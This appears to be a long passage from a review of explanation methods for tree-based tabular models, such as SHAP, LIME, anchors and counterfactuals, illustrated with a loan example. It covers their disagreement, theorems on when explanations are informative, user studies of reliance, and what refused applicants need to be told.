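The paper also treats a high score as good fidelity, although by its own formula a high score means that removing the top features barely changed the output. On a neural network, removing SHAP's top three features changed the output by 16%, and removing LIME's top three changed it by 2%. Yet the paper's overall trust score, which averages this measure with stability, is higher for LIME (0.81) than for SHAP (0.73).

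### Stable explanations can still be unfaithful

Studies also disagree on whether SHAP or LIME is more stable. Ralinirina and colleagues added small random changes to the inputs and scored the explanations from 0 to 1, where 1 means no change. SHAP scored 0.90 and LIME 0.70 on the random forest, and 0.98 and 0.66 on XGBoost. Corrales and colleagues instead measured the rate at which the explanation changes with the input, and found LIME more stable. On a neural network for heart disease, the average rate was 1.76 for SHAP and 0.16 for LIME. The rates were much closer on a random forest for thyroid cancer, at 1.97 and 1.65.

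An explanation method that gives everyone the same values is perfectly stable but useless. In Ralinirina and colleagues' audit, TreeSHAP gave every feature a value of zero for some of XGBoost's most confident predictions, and two all-zero explanations count as identical. SHAP values should add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, so all-zero values are hard to reconcile with a confident prediction and may point to a fault in the set-up.

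A faithful explanation of a tree ensemble sometimes has to change sharply when an input changes slightly. If A's income rises from 40 to 41, the score stays at 0, but income's SHAP value goes from −0.4 to +0.1 and its LIME weight from −0.85 to +0.85. These shifts reflect a real difference in how the model would respond to other changes, because reducing the debt to 30% would now bring the total to 4 instead of 2. A stability test would still penalize both methods for them.

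### How often do explanations disagree?

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) gave the problem its name and reports interviews with 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. All but one thought the raw values from different methods weren't comparable. They instead compared the top features, their order and their signs.

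Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Feature agreement, for example, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common, and signed rank agreement counts only those with the same rank and sign in both. The SHAP and LIME explanations for applicant A agree perfectly on all six measures, although LIME's numbers are about twice as large.

They then compared six methods on four datasets, two of them tabular. Four need the slope of the model's output, so only LIME and KernelSHAP work on trees. With a neural network trained on data about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated feature rankings for several defendants. In 86% of responses to a separate survey, practitioners either resolved such conflicts with an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or didn't know how to resolve them.

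In *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data*, Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025) compared methods for explaining tree models: three ways of computing SHAP values, two local surrogates (LIME and one other), and Tree Interpreter, which splits a forest's prediction into an average plus a contribution from each feature. On a random forest for German credit data with 23 features, the three SHAP methods had the same top ten, though KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP put only seven of them in the same positions. LIME shared six of the ten.

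These overlaps mean little without a comparison with chance. Two random lists of ten from 23 features would share 4.3 on average, so LIME's overlap of six is modest. On census data with 11 features, any two top-ten lists must share at least nine, so the 90% overlap that Ayad and colleagues report for several methods is the lowest possible. Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of seven features in the defendant data, where two random lists would share 71% on average.

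Explanations can also differ because the models do. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) compared SHAP rankings from different models that made the same predictions. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets, the rank correlation was below 0.5. The rankings mostly agreed between tree models and disagreed between tree and linear models. SHAP could still be faithful to both models when their rankings disagree, so even a faithful explanation of one model may not describe the world accurately.

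### Which data make disagreement worse?

Interactions between features are one reason the methods disagree. The loan model adds the effect of time in the job to the score independently of the other features, so the methods differ only in scale for that feature. SHAP gives it ±1, LIME gives it ±2, and moving it across its threshold changes the score by 2. The methods disagree beyond scale only on income and debt, which interact. Thackshanaramana argues that interactions also widen the gap between tree and linear models, and that more data won't close it.

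Correlated features are another cause of disagreement, because they make SHAP's value functions diverge. For applicant C, interventional SHAP ranks time in the job above income, and conditional SHAP reverses them. LIME gives the same order as interventional SHAP. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) scored SHAP's faithfulness on a scale where random attributions get about 0. The average was 0.63 for California house prices and 0.29 for wine data with 11 correlated chemical measurements. The two datasets also differ in other ways, so correlation may not explain the whole gap.

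Krishna and colleagues found more disagreement on German credit data, with 20 features, than on the defendant data, with seven. They suggest this is because more features allow more possible rankings. Near-ties must also add to the disagreement. C's interventional values, for example, are 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9 in size, so a small difference in method can reorder them.

*Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) tested LIME, KernelSHAP and single-feature removal on 32 datasets. The quality of the explanations depended mainly on the complexity of the data and the distributions of the features, and more accurate models didn't always have better explanations.

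### Testing against a known answer

Most measures only compare methods with one another, because nobody knows the correct attributions for a real model, as *XAI-Units* (2025) points out. That benchmark is modelled on software unit tests, which check code on small problems with known answers. The loan model can serve as such a test because we can read its trees.

The known answer has to describe the trained model, though, not just the data. Ayad and colleagues generated 24 two-feature datasets. The outcome depended equally on both features in half of them and only on the first in the rest. They found that LIME and the other local surrogate overstated irrelevant features, that Tree Interpreter was the most sensitive to noise, and that the SHAP methods tended to favour one of two equally important features.

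But their correct answers came from the rule that generated the data, not from the models being explained. In one dataset where both features mattered equally, the random forest's own importance scores were 0.69 and 0.31, so an explanation that split the credit evenly might describe the data better than it describes the forest. In another, only the first feature mattered, and the second had a correlation of 0.9 with it. The decision tree ignored the second feature, but the answer key gave it an importance of 0.9, so an explanation that correctly gave it zero would have scored worse.

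Testing with a planted shortcut avoids this mistake. Sarpong and Commey describe a test for text classifiers in which researchers add a telltale word to the training data, confirm that the trained model relies on it, and check whether each explanation method ranks it near the top. A lender could do the same by adding an artificial column to its data. The test shows whether a method can find one strong feature, but not whether it divides credit properly among several weaker ones.

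### Is one of the methods wrong?

Krishna and colleagues see disagreement between methods as a warning that practitioners may be relying on misleading explanations. If all the methods are meant to measure the same thing, at least one must be wrong whenever they differ. Sarpong and Commey argue that disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a value function, a baseline and a way of changing the inputs, and that otherwise it reflects differences in those choices.

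Shanklin and colleagues extend this argument to the measures of faithfulness. They say that requiring an explanation to be faithful leaves three choices open: which changed inputs to test, what result counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. The explanation's purpose may settle only some of these choices.

Evidence can help decide which of the two readings fits a particular case. If two methods use the same value function and background data, any difference beyond sampling noise is an error in at least one of them. We can also check each method against its own target. In the loan model, SHAP's and LIME's definitions give exactly −0.4 and −0.85 for A's income, so the methods disagree there because they address different questions. A sharper test uses a column that the model ignores and that is unrelated to every other feature. SHAP with any of the value functions,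 LIME and an optimal counterfactual should all leave it out, so any weight it gets beyond sampling noise is an error on either reading.

The "different questions" defence is easy to abuse, because a method's supporters can always say after a failed test that it was meant to measure something else. They should have to state beforehand what it measures, in a form that predicts something about the model's outputs. LIME's −0.85 is accurate as a description of income's average effect among artificial neighbours, but not as a prediction of what a raise alone would do for A.

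Agreement between methods needs the same scrutiny. SHAP and LIME both count low income against applicant A. They also both rank debt first for applicant C, even though the model would refuse C at any level of debt.

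## What can a reader conclude about the model from one explanation?

Suppose applicant A learns that the model refused the loan and that debt had a SHAP value of −1.4. A can't conclude from this value that the model refuses other people with high debt, although in the loan example it does. If the model can be arbitrarily complex, a SHAP explanation of A's refusal is compatible with any set of decisions about any other applicants we list.

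A reader can conclude more from two kinds of explanation, a rule with no exceptions and a counterfactual that is provably the nearest one, because each establishes the model's decision for a whole region of cases.

### Which models remain possible?

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) compare two sets of models. The first contains every model that the reader considers possible and that makes the known prediction. The second contains only the models from the first set for which the explanation would also be correct.

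A reader can compare the set of models that fit the prediction with the set that also fit the explanation by drawing a random sample of other cases and listing every combination of outputs that the models in each set could give them. The explanation is informative if, for large enough samples, the second list has some chance of being shorter than the first. A shorter list means the reader can rule out some behaviour that the prediction alone left open.

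Suppose A knows that the lender uses just one of three tests: income above 40, debt of at most 30%, or more than 2 years in the job. A passes only the third and is refused, so the lender must be using the income or debt test. If A then learns that a debt of 30% would have led to approval, only the debt test remains, and A can predict the decision for anybody. If the lender had explained only that A's score was too low, the explanation would have been perfectly faithful, but A would have learned nothing beyond the refusal and could not have ruled out either test.

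An explanation can exclude infinitely many models and still be uninformative. Suppose a reader learns only that no tree in the model splits at an income of exactly 35. For each model this excludes, a nearly identical one remains that splits at a slightly lower income and makes the same predictions for everyone in a given sample.

### What the theorems establish for trees

The table gives the results for decision trees. They assume continuous features, and SHAP values computed with the interventional rule.

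| Explanation | Trees of any depth | Trees with a known depth limit |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP values | uninformative | informative |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | uninformative | informative |
| Anchor with precision of 100% | informative | informative |
| Counterfactual that may not be the nearest | uninformative | informative |
| Nearest counterfactual | informative | informative |

The proof for SHAP starts from the mixtures of A's values and other people's that the interventional rule uses. Apart from the overall average, every term involves at least one of A's exact values, such as an income of exactly 35. With continuous features, a random sample of other people almost surely shares none of these values. We can therefore change the model without changing A's explanation:

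1. Pick any finite sample of other applicants and any scores that the model could give them.
2. Put each of these applicants in a tiny leaf with the chosen score, small enough to avoid A's exact values.
3. Adjust the score in some other region, also away from A's values, until the overall average is what it was before.

The same argument applies to models that add up a separate function of each feature. SHAP recovers the contribution of A's income exactly in such a model, but if the income function can jump anywhere, its value at an income of 35 puts no limit on its value at 36.

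The proof assumes continuous features, so it doesn't cover the many real tables with features such as yes/no answers or whole numbers of years, where many people share the same value. The reader may also know where the thresholds are, and Günther and colleagues show that SHAP is informative for functions that are constant on each cell of a known grid.

The loan model is one of these. A's score is 0 and the SHAP values add up to −0.8, so the average score of the 20 past applicants must be 0.8, which makes 16 points in total. If we already know the scores of all the other cells, we can work out that the four people with high income, low debt and a long time in the job must score 4 each. We couldn't have worked that out from A's prediction alone.

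Even a known grid may not help if two features always equal each other, like income and the payroll record that repeats it. SHAP also uses the model's outputs for impossible combinations, where the two features differ. Two models could therefore treat every real person the same way and still produce different SHAP values. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP can then be uninformative for a reader who already knows the average output.

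A depth limit makes explanations informative because it limits the number of leaves in the tree. A tree of depth 3 has at most eight. Suppose A is refused, and seven other applicants stand in a line, each further from A than the last on every feature, with decisions that alternate between approval and refusal. Eight leaves are just enough to fit these eight decisions. An approved counterfactual on the other side of A would make nine alternating decisions, which need nine leaves, so it rules out this pattern among the original eight applicants.

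That is enough to count as informative, although few applicants would care that one zigzag is impossible. Günther and colleagues therefore treat informativeness as a minimum requirement and don't claim that it makes an explanation useful.

### Explanations that cover a region

"Debt over 30%" is a perfect anchor for A's refusal, so A can conclude that the model refuses everyone with debt over 30%. "Income 40 or less" has a precision of 90%, and the exceptions could be anywhere in that income range. Any ten people we name in that range might all be exceptions, because the model could have a tiny leaf around each of them, and those ten leaves would take up almost none of the 10% that are exceptions.

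Perfect precision is hard to establish by sampling. If 1,000 randomly drawn cases all receive the same decision, the true share of exceptions could still be as high as about 0.3% at the 95% confidence level. In a tree-based model, a guarantee requires checking the trees. According to *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2023), logic solvers can analyse large random forests efficiently, so they could provide such guarantees.

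A reader can also infer the model's decisions across a region from the nearest counterfactual, because every case closer to A must receive A's decision. In raw units (thousands, percentage points and years), A's nearest approval is 5 units away. Someone with an income of 37 thousand, debt of 33% and 4 years in the job is 4 units from A, so the model must refuse them too, however many trees it has. If A is told only that some distant profile would be approved, A learns the decision for that profile alone.

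Exact solvers such as OCEAN and CPCF provide this guarantee for tree ensembles, because they prove that their counterfactuals are the nearest. Günther and colleagues are therefore too pessimistic about tree ensembles when they write that counterfactuals in practice lack the guarantee because they come from heuristic searches. The reader still needs to know how the solver measured distance and which changes it considered. If it held age fixed, the guarantee covers only people of exactly A's age, which is almost nobody when age is measured continuously.

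Collecting more explanations doesn't necessarily help. Günther and colleagues prove that any finite number of SHAP explanations remains uninformative for trees of unlimited depth, so even if a feature's SHAP value is zero for a thousand applicants, the model could still use that feature for the next one. Yet analysts often ignore a feature if the average size of its SHAP values over many cases is small, a practice that *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) examines.

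The same result holds for imperfect anchors only if they don't overlap. In the loan data, the model refuses nine of the ten people with low incomes. Two of the ten have low debt, and the model refuses one of them. The other must be the only person with a low income whom the model accepts, so the two imperfect rules together imply a rule without exceptions, that the model refuses all eight people with low incomes and high debt.

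Someone who chooses the cases can learn far more about the model from nearest counterfactuals. In *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025) use them to reconstruct a tree ensemble's entire decision function.

### Do real ensembles count as shallow?

The more favourable column of the table formally applies to real ensembles because their depth is limited, but its guarantee is too weak to be useful in practice. This conclusion follows from the theorems but is not a finding of Günther and colleagues.

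A single tree can reproduce any tree ensemble, and Vidal and colleagues prove that the smallest such tree is at most as deep as the ensemble's trees put together. For T trees of depth K, the limit is TK, so one tree of depth 600 at most can reproduce a hundred trees of depth 6. Vidal and colleagues add that usually only contrived ensembles reach this limit.

However, the proof compares the two sets of models on a sample large enough to use up every leaf. A tree of depth 600 can have 2⁶⁰⁰ leaves, or about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰. A smaller sample might also reveal a difference, but the proof doesn't establish that.

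A much more compact tree doesn't always exist. *On Computing Optimal Tree Ensembles* (Komusiewicz, Kunz and colleagues, 2023) proves that a single tree can need more than 10¹⁰⁰ splits to represent an ensemble of 101 trees with 63 splits each.

The argument also has a gap, because the theorem doesn't show whether the explanation excludes anything more for a reader who already knows the model's size. Knowing that the model consists of 100 trees of depth 6, for example, already excludes many trees of depth 600.

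### Would changing one feature help?

Many readers only want to know whether raising a feature would raise or lower the score. SHAP can't always answer this either. In a model with a single feature, the SHAP value is the output minus the average output. Two such models that give A the same output and have the same average output will therefore give A the same SHAP value, even if raising the feature slightly would raise A's score in one model and lower it in the other.

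*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) extends this to many features. Its theorem covers methods that, like SHAP, have the efficiency property and explain a sum of one-feature functions by explaining each function separately.

A reader might use a rule to guess from a feature's SHAP value whether raising that feature helps or hurts. For any such rule, the worst success rate among models where a raise helps and the worst among models where a raise hurts can't add up to more than 100%. A coin flip reaches the same total, since it is right 50% of the time in each case.

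The theorem as stated covers neural networks but not tree ensembles. It requires a class of models that includes continuous piecewise linear functions, and a tree ensemble's output changes in steps.

These failures also occur outside the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, in a family of simple curves with one random coefficient, the attribution has the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of the curves. They also trained small neural networks on five tabular datasets, including one of credit applications, and used SHAP and LIME to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost all the tests. LIME sometimes did much better, but their version drew its artificial cases close to the case being explained, unlike LIME's default for tables.

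Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on changed versions of the case instead. For one question about ten features of a model whose output changes smoothly with its inputs, they estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of the cases where the features matter, with no false alarms.

Tree ensembles need far fewer runs because, with the other features fixed, one run for each interval between a feature's thresholds covers every value of that feature. A's income needs only one extra run.

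A ranking of features may not carry over to the next version of the model either. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves, with a proof checked in the software Lean, that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear (closely correlated). The model from one training run might rely on income and the model from the next on the payroll record. A ranking that stayed the same across both runs would be wrong about one of the models. The alternative is to leave the two features unranked.

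### How much does the worst case matter?

Günther and colleagues count only what a reader can exclude with certainty, which is the strictest part of their framework. Their proofs start from a sample of applicants and construct a model around it, whereas a real lender's model exists before the next applicants arrive. If that model refuses 90% of people with low incomes, the chance that it approves all ten of a random ten is one in ten billion. The 90% anchor is therefore useful to anyone who accepts those odds, even though the framework classes it as uninformative for deep trees. Günther and colleagues leave conclusions that hold with high probability to future work.

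This reply is a weaker defense of SHAP. A's SHAP values determine the average score, so the scores of many future applicants should average about 0.8, but A still can't tell which applicants will score well.

Another reply is that readers know more about models than the theorems assume, for example that learning algorithms don't put tiny leaves around people outside the training data. However, an ensemble can create tiny regions where the leaves of different trees overlap. Günther and colleagues illustrate this with a random forest whose decision flips back just beyond the counterfactual. A reader may well be right to expect similar people to get similar decisions, but the explanation provides no evidence for this.

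*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) measures the value of an explanation by how much it improves decisions on a stated task. Its ideal decision maker knows exactly how features, predictions and outcomes are related, and gains nothing from an explanation because it is computed from features and a prediction the decision maker already has. In the deep-tree theorems, the reader knows too little to extend one person's explanation to anyone else. Real readers fall between these two, so the value of an explanation depends on what else they know.

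A lender can supply some of that knowledge. Günther and colleagues show that a counterfactual becomes informative if the reader also learns its score and a limit on how steeply the model's output can change. Dividing the score by that limit gives a radius within which the decision can't change. They prove a similar result for gradients (the slopes of the output) when the lender guarantees that they change slowly near the case.

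A tree's output changes in jumps, so a limit on steepness doesn't suit it, but the lender can directly state the region where the model approves applicants. The model will approve A at any income if A's debt is at most 30% and A has been in the job for more than 2 years.

A counterfactual would cover even more people if the lender guaranteed that the score never falls when income rises, debt falls or time in the job increases, which is true of the loan model. The counterfactual with A's income, a debt of 30% and 4 years in the job would then imply approval for everyone with at least that income, no more than that debt and at least that long in the job.

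## Do explanations help people predict, check or correct the model?

Suppose a model refuses applicant A a loan, and a loan officer sees the SHAP values that explain the refusal. The officer can override the refusal if A seems likely to repay. But the SHAP values depend only on the model, so they would be the same whether A went on to repay the loan or default. Even a perfectly faithful explanation may therefore not help the officer tell a good refusal from a bad one.

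In experiments, people usually make better decisions with a model's prediction than without one, but adding an explanation improves their decisions only slightly on average. Some explanations make people more confident without making them more accurate. So far, no family of explanations has reliably outperformed the others.

### Four different outcomes

Studies of whether explanations "work" measure at least four things:

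- Prediction: can people work out what the model will decide about a new case?
- Decision accuracy: do people make better decisions with the model's help?
- Error detection: do people accept the model's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong?
- Satisfaction: do people find the explanation clear, trust it or feel confident?

An explanation can help people predict, check or correct a model without helping them do all three. Someone who knows the rule "refuse if debt is over 30%" can perfectly predict the model's decisions about applicants A and B, but can't tell from the rule whether either would repay.

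In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) found that neither people's success at predicting the AI's output nor their opinions of the system indicated how well they would do on real decisions with its help. The study used a nutrition task, not tabular data, but the result is a good reason to treat the four outcomes separately.

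### What an explanation adds to a prediction

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined the results of 27 articles about classification tasks. People who received predictions with explanations did better than people working alone, in comparisons covering 4,589 participants. They did only slightly better than people who received predictions without explanations, in comparisons covering 7,706 participants. The second comparison isolates the effect of the explanations. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so even the small average gain over predictions alone may be too high.

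Haag found no significant difference between feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples, counting anchors as counterfactuals. The comparison had only a few articles for each type, out of 27 in total, so the types could still differ by a modest amount.

Results seem more favourable in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that adds new studies automatically, where AI help improved people's performance more when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). But the improvement is measured against people working alone, so it includes the effect of the prediction itself. Studies with explanations may also have differed in other ways, such as how accurate the AI was. Overall, people and AI together did better than people alone, but did not outperform the better of the two working alone.

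Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that earlier studies found gains from explanations only when the AI was more accurate than both the person and the team. Suppose a loan officer judges 65% of applications correctly and the model judges 80% correctly. Anything that persuades the officer to agree with the model more often, even a meaningless chart, will tend to raise the officer's accuracy towards 80%. To exceed 80%, the officer has to know when to disagree with the model. If the model were right only 55% of the time, the same chart would make the officer's decisions worse.

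### Four explanations of the same loan decisions

One experiment closely resembles the loan example and covers four of the five families. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) asked 288 people recruited online to accept or reject eight loan applications, after they had practised on another eight. One group saw only the applications. A second group also saw a 100-tree random forest's prediction, its confidence and its accuracy on test data. The other four groups saw all this plus one kind of explanation: a SHAP bar chart, an anchor, three nearest neighbours or three counterfactuals.

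No explanation improved accuracy significantly. Cau and Spano required a p-value below 0.01 because they were testing several hypotheses. Counterfactuals came closest (p = 0.015), followed by SHAP (p = 0.035). The estimated effects would raise an accuracy of 50% to about 60% with counterfactuals and 58% with SHAP. But Cau and Spano name the group without AI as their baseline, so the forest's advice, rather than the explanations, could account for much of this gain.

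The paper's abstract still says that counterfactuals improved overall accuracy. This claim relies on an exploratory analysis that separated right advice from wrong advice. The paper reports that when the advice was right, counterfactuals made people follow it more often but tended to lower their accuracy. These can't both be true, because following right advice is the same as making the right decision.

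The numbers are consistent if they describe how the effect of counterfactuals differed between right and wrong advice. People with counterfactuals would then have made better decisions than people without them when the forest was wrong, and about equally good ones when it was right. This would be very useful, but confirming it would take a new experiment designed to test for it.

Nearest neighbours had no measurable effect, although their display looked almost the same as the counterfactual display. Cau and Spano chose the neighbours by straight-line distance between the standardised files, so the forest may have processed those neighbours differently from the applicant. Neighbours chosen by the forest's own proximity measure might work better.

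*Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?* (Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai, 2023) compared SHAP with counterfactuals on a different task. With the help of a gradient-boosted model, 559 crowd workers estimated how likely each of 30 defendants was to reoffend before trial. Some saw SHAP explanations listing every feature that raised or lowered the risk score, in order of importance, and others saw only the top feature in each direction. Some counterfactuals could change any of the model's six features, and others were limited to three.

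The two kinds of explanation helped people in different ways, such as in judging how accurate or fair the model was. Neither improved all three of the qualities measured in people's own predictions, which were accuracy, fairness and reliability.

### Why people accept wrong advice

In Cau and Spano's experiment, participants often accepted wrong advice (over-reliance) and often rejected correct advice (under-reliance). The researchers chose the eight applications so that the forest was wrong about three, but told participants that its accuracy was 83%. The table averages the results for each kind of advice.

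| Forest's advice | Forest's confidence | Applications | How often people followed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | high | 2 | 88% |
| Right | low | 3 | 57% |
| Wrong | high | 2 | 79% |
| Wrong | low | 1 | 72% |

Across all eight applications, people followed right advice 69% of the time and wrong advice 77% of the time. They made the right decision in 52% of cases, and would have done so in 62.5% if they had always agreed with the forest. Most of them saw an explanation, so explanations didn't prevent over-reliance. We can't tell from these averages whether explanations made over-reliance worse, because they also include people who saw only the prediction.

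One likely reason is that the forest and the participants used the same columns, so an application that looks sound but has something wrong with it can lead both to the wrong answer. An explanation based on those columns then confirms the person's first impression. For example, "debt is over 30%" is a sensible reason for a refusal even when the refusal is a mistake.

Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026), in *Overlooked and Underutilized*, argue that people who face a long list of feature scores often rely on a quick impression to save effort, and stop checking because the list looks rigorous. The paper cites an experiment in which people who saw clear feature weights were worse at detecting a faulty model than people who saw no weights.

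An explanation is more likely to expose an error when the reader has relevant information that is missing from the model's inputs. Suppose the officer knows that A is about to pay off a car loan. The SHAP values show that debt lowered A's score the most, and the counterfactual shows that A would be approved with a debt of 30%. The officer now has a specific reason to override the refusal. If the officer didn't know about the car loan, the same explanations would only make the refusal look reasonable.

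Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, studied how people combine their own intuition with an AI's advice. Participants thought aloud while making predictions, including of people's incomes, with either feature contributions or similar examples as explanations. According to Cau and Spano's summary, examples improved accuracy over having no AI when the AI was right. Feature contributions tended to increase over-reliance when the AI was wrong.

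Karolczak and Stefanowski expect prototypes to reduce over-reliance. If the model's typical "good borrower" looks nothing like the loan officer's, the officer should look more closely. This is plausible, but they argue for it without reporting a new experiment. The broad study they cite for people's preference for examples used images, text and audio. They acknowledge that nobody can take in a row of 500 columns at a glance, so they favour prototypes built from a few related features. Researchers have yet to develop a successful method of this kind for tables.

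### Can people predict what the model will do?

Some experimental evidence suggests that prototypes help people predict the model. Tan and colleagues asked 42 crowd workers to guess whether a tree ensemble would classify cars as fuel-efficient. Each person saw either prototypes or SHAP plots and then judged 13 cars, two of which were checks on attention and ability. The prototype group predicted the model correctly 79% of the time and the SHAP group 72%. The groups were about equally confident (2.78 and 2.74 on a 1–4 scale).

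The difference was less than one car per person. The p-value of 0.035 comes from a one-sided test, which checks only whether prototypes did better, and a two-sided test would give about 0.07. The study had no group without an explanation, so it can't show how much either explanation helped. One participant in the prototype group worked out that the model treated cars with small engines as efficient, but many people would guess that without an explanation.

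*Features of Explainability* (2022) compared counterfactuals with causal explanations, which name a feature's value as a reason for the decision. People were more satisfied with counterfactuals and trusted them more, but were only slightly more accurate with them. Judging by satisfaction alone would have overestimated how much the counterfactuals helped.

### Confidence without accuracy

The gap between confidence and accuracy also appears among professional case reviewers. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) reports on 3,735 case reviews by 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts. The cases came from five datasets, one of which consisted of real financial transactions. For each case, participants saw a risk score, either alone or with an explanation from one of eight versions of SHAP, and decided whether the case was risky. The study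 compares only versions of SHAP, so it can't rank the five families.

The table shows odds ratios for five of the versions. An odds ratio of 1 means no effect. If someone would otherwise report strong confidence in 40% of cases, an odds ratio of 1.58 would raise that to 51%. The ratios for accuracy and confidence are relative to seeing no explanation, and those for clarity are relative to the average explanation.

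| How SHAP fills in unknown features | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional rule | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Each feature drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Conditional rule | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Values from counterfactual cases | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Average values | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |

None of the eight versions had a significant effect on accuracy. The last three in the table raised confidence substantially, although their accuracy ratios were almost exactly 1. People found a different version clearest, so even clarity and confidence did not rise together.

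The accuracy estimates are imprecise. For the version with the highest ratio, the 95% interval is about 0.8 to 1.7. If people were right 70% of the time without an explanation, their accuracy with this version could be anywhere from 66% to 80%. A useful improvement is therefore possible, but the study gives a lender no reason to expect one.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also checked whether the usual technical measures predicted people's reactions. Explanations that did well on removal tests were no clearer to participants and did not make them more confident. Participants were less confident when explanations concentrated on a few features, although designers often assume that shorter explanations are easier to use. A lender therefore can't rely on a fidelity score instead of testing an explanation on its staff.

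Explanations can raise people's confidence without improving their accuracy. A reason makes a decision easier to justify, so people feel surer of it, but their accuracy improves only if the reason corrects more decisions than it makes wrong. An explanation that is hard to understand can also seem less useful than it is. Cau and Spano's participants rated counterfactuals as harder to understand than SHAP charts, yet estimated accuracy was higher with counterfactuals. If the lender had asked which display people preferred, it might have dropped the more promising one.

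### Does expertise change which method works best?

In *Are Explanations Helpful?*, Wang and Yin (2021) compared a familiar subject with an unfamiliar one. They asked 782 people to predict whether defendants would reoffend, and 561 people to predict whether spruce or fir was the main type of tree in an area. In a pilot study, 83% of participants said they knew more about the first subject.

Wang and Yin tested whether explanations improved people's understanding of a model, helped them recognise when it was uncertain, and led them to trust it the right amount. Each person predicted the outcome of 32 cases, first alone and then again after seeing the model's prediction. Some saw only the prediction, while others also saw the overall importance of each feature, each feature's contribution to that prediction, the nearest neighbours or counterfactuals.

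Their later article, *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, reports three experiments. When people knew little about the subject, many of the explanations achieved none of these goals. When they knew more, feature contributions achieved more of the goals than the other types did, even with a complex model. Familiarity may affect both whether explanations help and which type works best. But members of the public who feel they know something about crime are not experts, so a judge or probation officer might respond differently.

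Studies of professionals are inconclusive. The fraud analysts in Oliveira e Silva and colleagues' study were about 12% faster than the other participants on a typical case, but not significantly more accurate or confident. The published analysis doesn't show whether the analysts responded differently to particular versions of SHAP. In *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and Vaithianathan (2021) tested four types of explanation with child-welfare screeners, who found the contributions of individual features the most useful. This is evidence of what the screeners preferred, but people's preferences have been a poor guide to their performance.

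Technical training doesn't seem to prevent over-reliance either. Karolczak and Stefanowski cite research in which data scientists placed blind trust in feature-based explanations. Cau and Spano split the participants in their experiment into halves by "need for cognition", a measure of how much a person enjoys demanding mental work, and found no significant difference in accuracy between the halves.

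### What the experiments can't settle

Many of these studies are too small to detect the effects that seem most likely. In Cau and Spano's experiment, each group had 48 people and made 384 decisions. Even if the decisions were independent, comparing two groups at the 0.01 significance threshold would reliably detect only differences of about 12 percentage points or more. Detecting a 5-point difference would take about 2,300 decisions per group. Everyone also judged the same eight applications, so a different eight might have favoured a different explanation.

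Other studies are much smaller. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) had 20 participants, ten novices and ten experts, and was designed to measure usability and satisfaction. Studies this small can reveal a confusing screen, but they can't show that experts and novices need different explanations unless the difference is very large.

The participants and incentives also differ from those in a bank. Cau and Spano's participants rated their experience of approving loans at 1.8 out of 5 and earned an extra 12 pence for each correct decision. A decision counted as correct if it matched the recorded outcome of the application, whether or not the loan was a good one. A loan officer reviews hundreds of applications, learns how some of the loans turn out and has to answer for the bad ones. This could make the officer read explanations more carefully or get used to skipping them.

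Most of the experiments also included far more errors or far harder cases than people would see in everyday use, or didn't report results separately for wrong advice. Cau and Spano's forest was wrong on one in six of its test cases. At that rate, a person who checks every explanation will usually find nothing to correct, and people who stay alert for a session of eight decisions may not stay alert for a whole working day.

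Some researchers use language models in place of human participants, which would make large studies cheap. Corrales and colleagues report higher satisfaction with SHAP than with LIME or anchors, but a language model produced all the ratings, so they don't show what people would prefer. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) checks such substitutes against human results. One of its tests, on 300 questions, checks whether simulated participants reproduce the order found among people, who were most accurate with counterfactuals, then with causal explanations, then with no explanation. Three conditions have only six possible orders, so a random order would match the human one a sixth of the time.

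## What does a person refused by a model need to be told?

The model refused applicant C, who has low debt, an income of 35 thousand and one year in their job. C may want to understand the reasons, contest the refusal or get a loan later, and each requires different information. A rule with no exceptions gives C the reasons, and the nearest counterfactuals show how to get approved. No explanation method shows by itself whether the refusal was a mistake. To find out, C needs to see the data the lender used, test corrections to it and present other evidence to someone who can change the decision.

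EU and US law both give refused applicants a right to an explanation, but neither prescribes a method for producing one.

### Three needs

In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) distinguish contesting a decision from seeking recourse. People who contest a decision believe it was wrong and want it changed, while those who seek recourse accept it and want a different one next time. People seeking recourse can therefore treat the lender's advice as help, but someone contesting a refusal has to find an error that the lender may prefer to hide.

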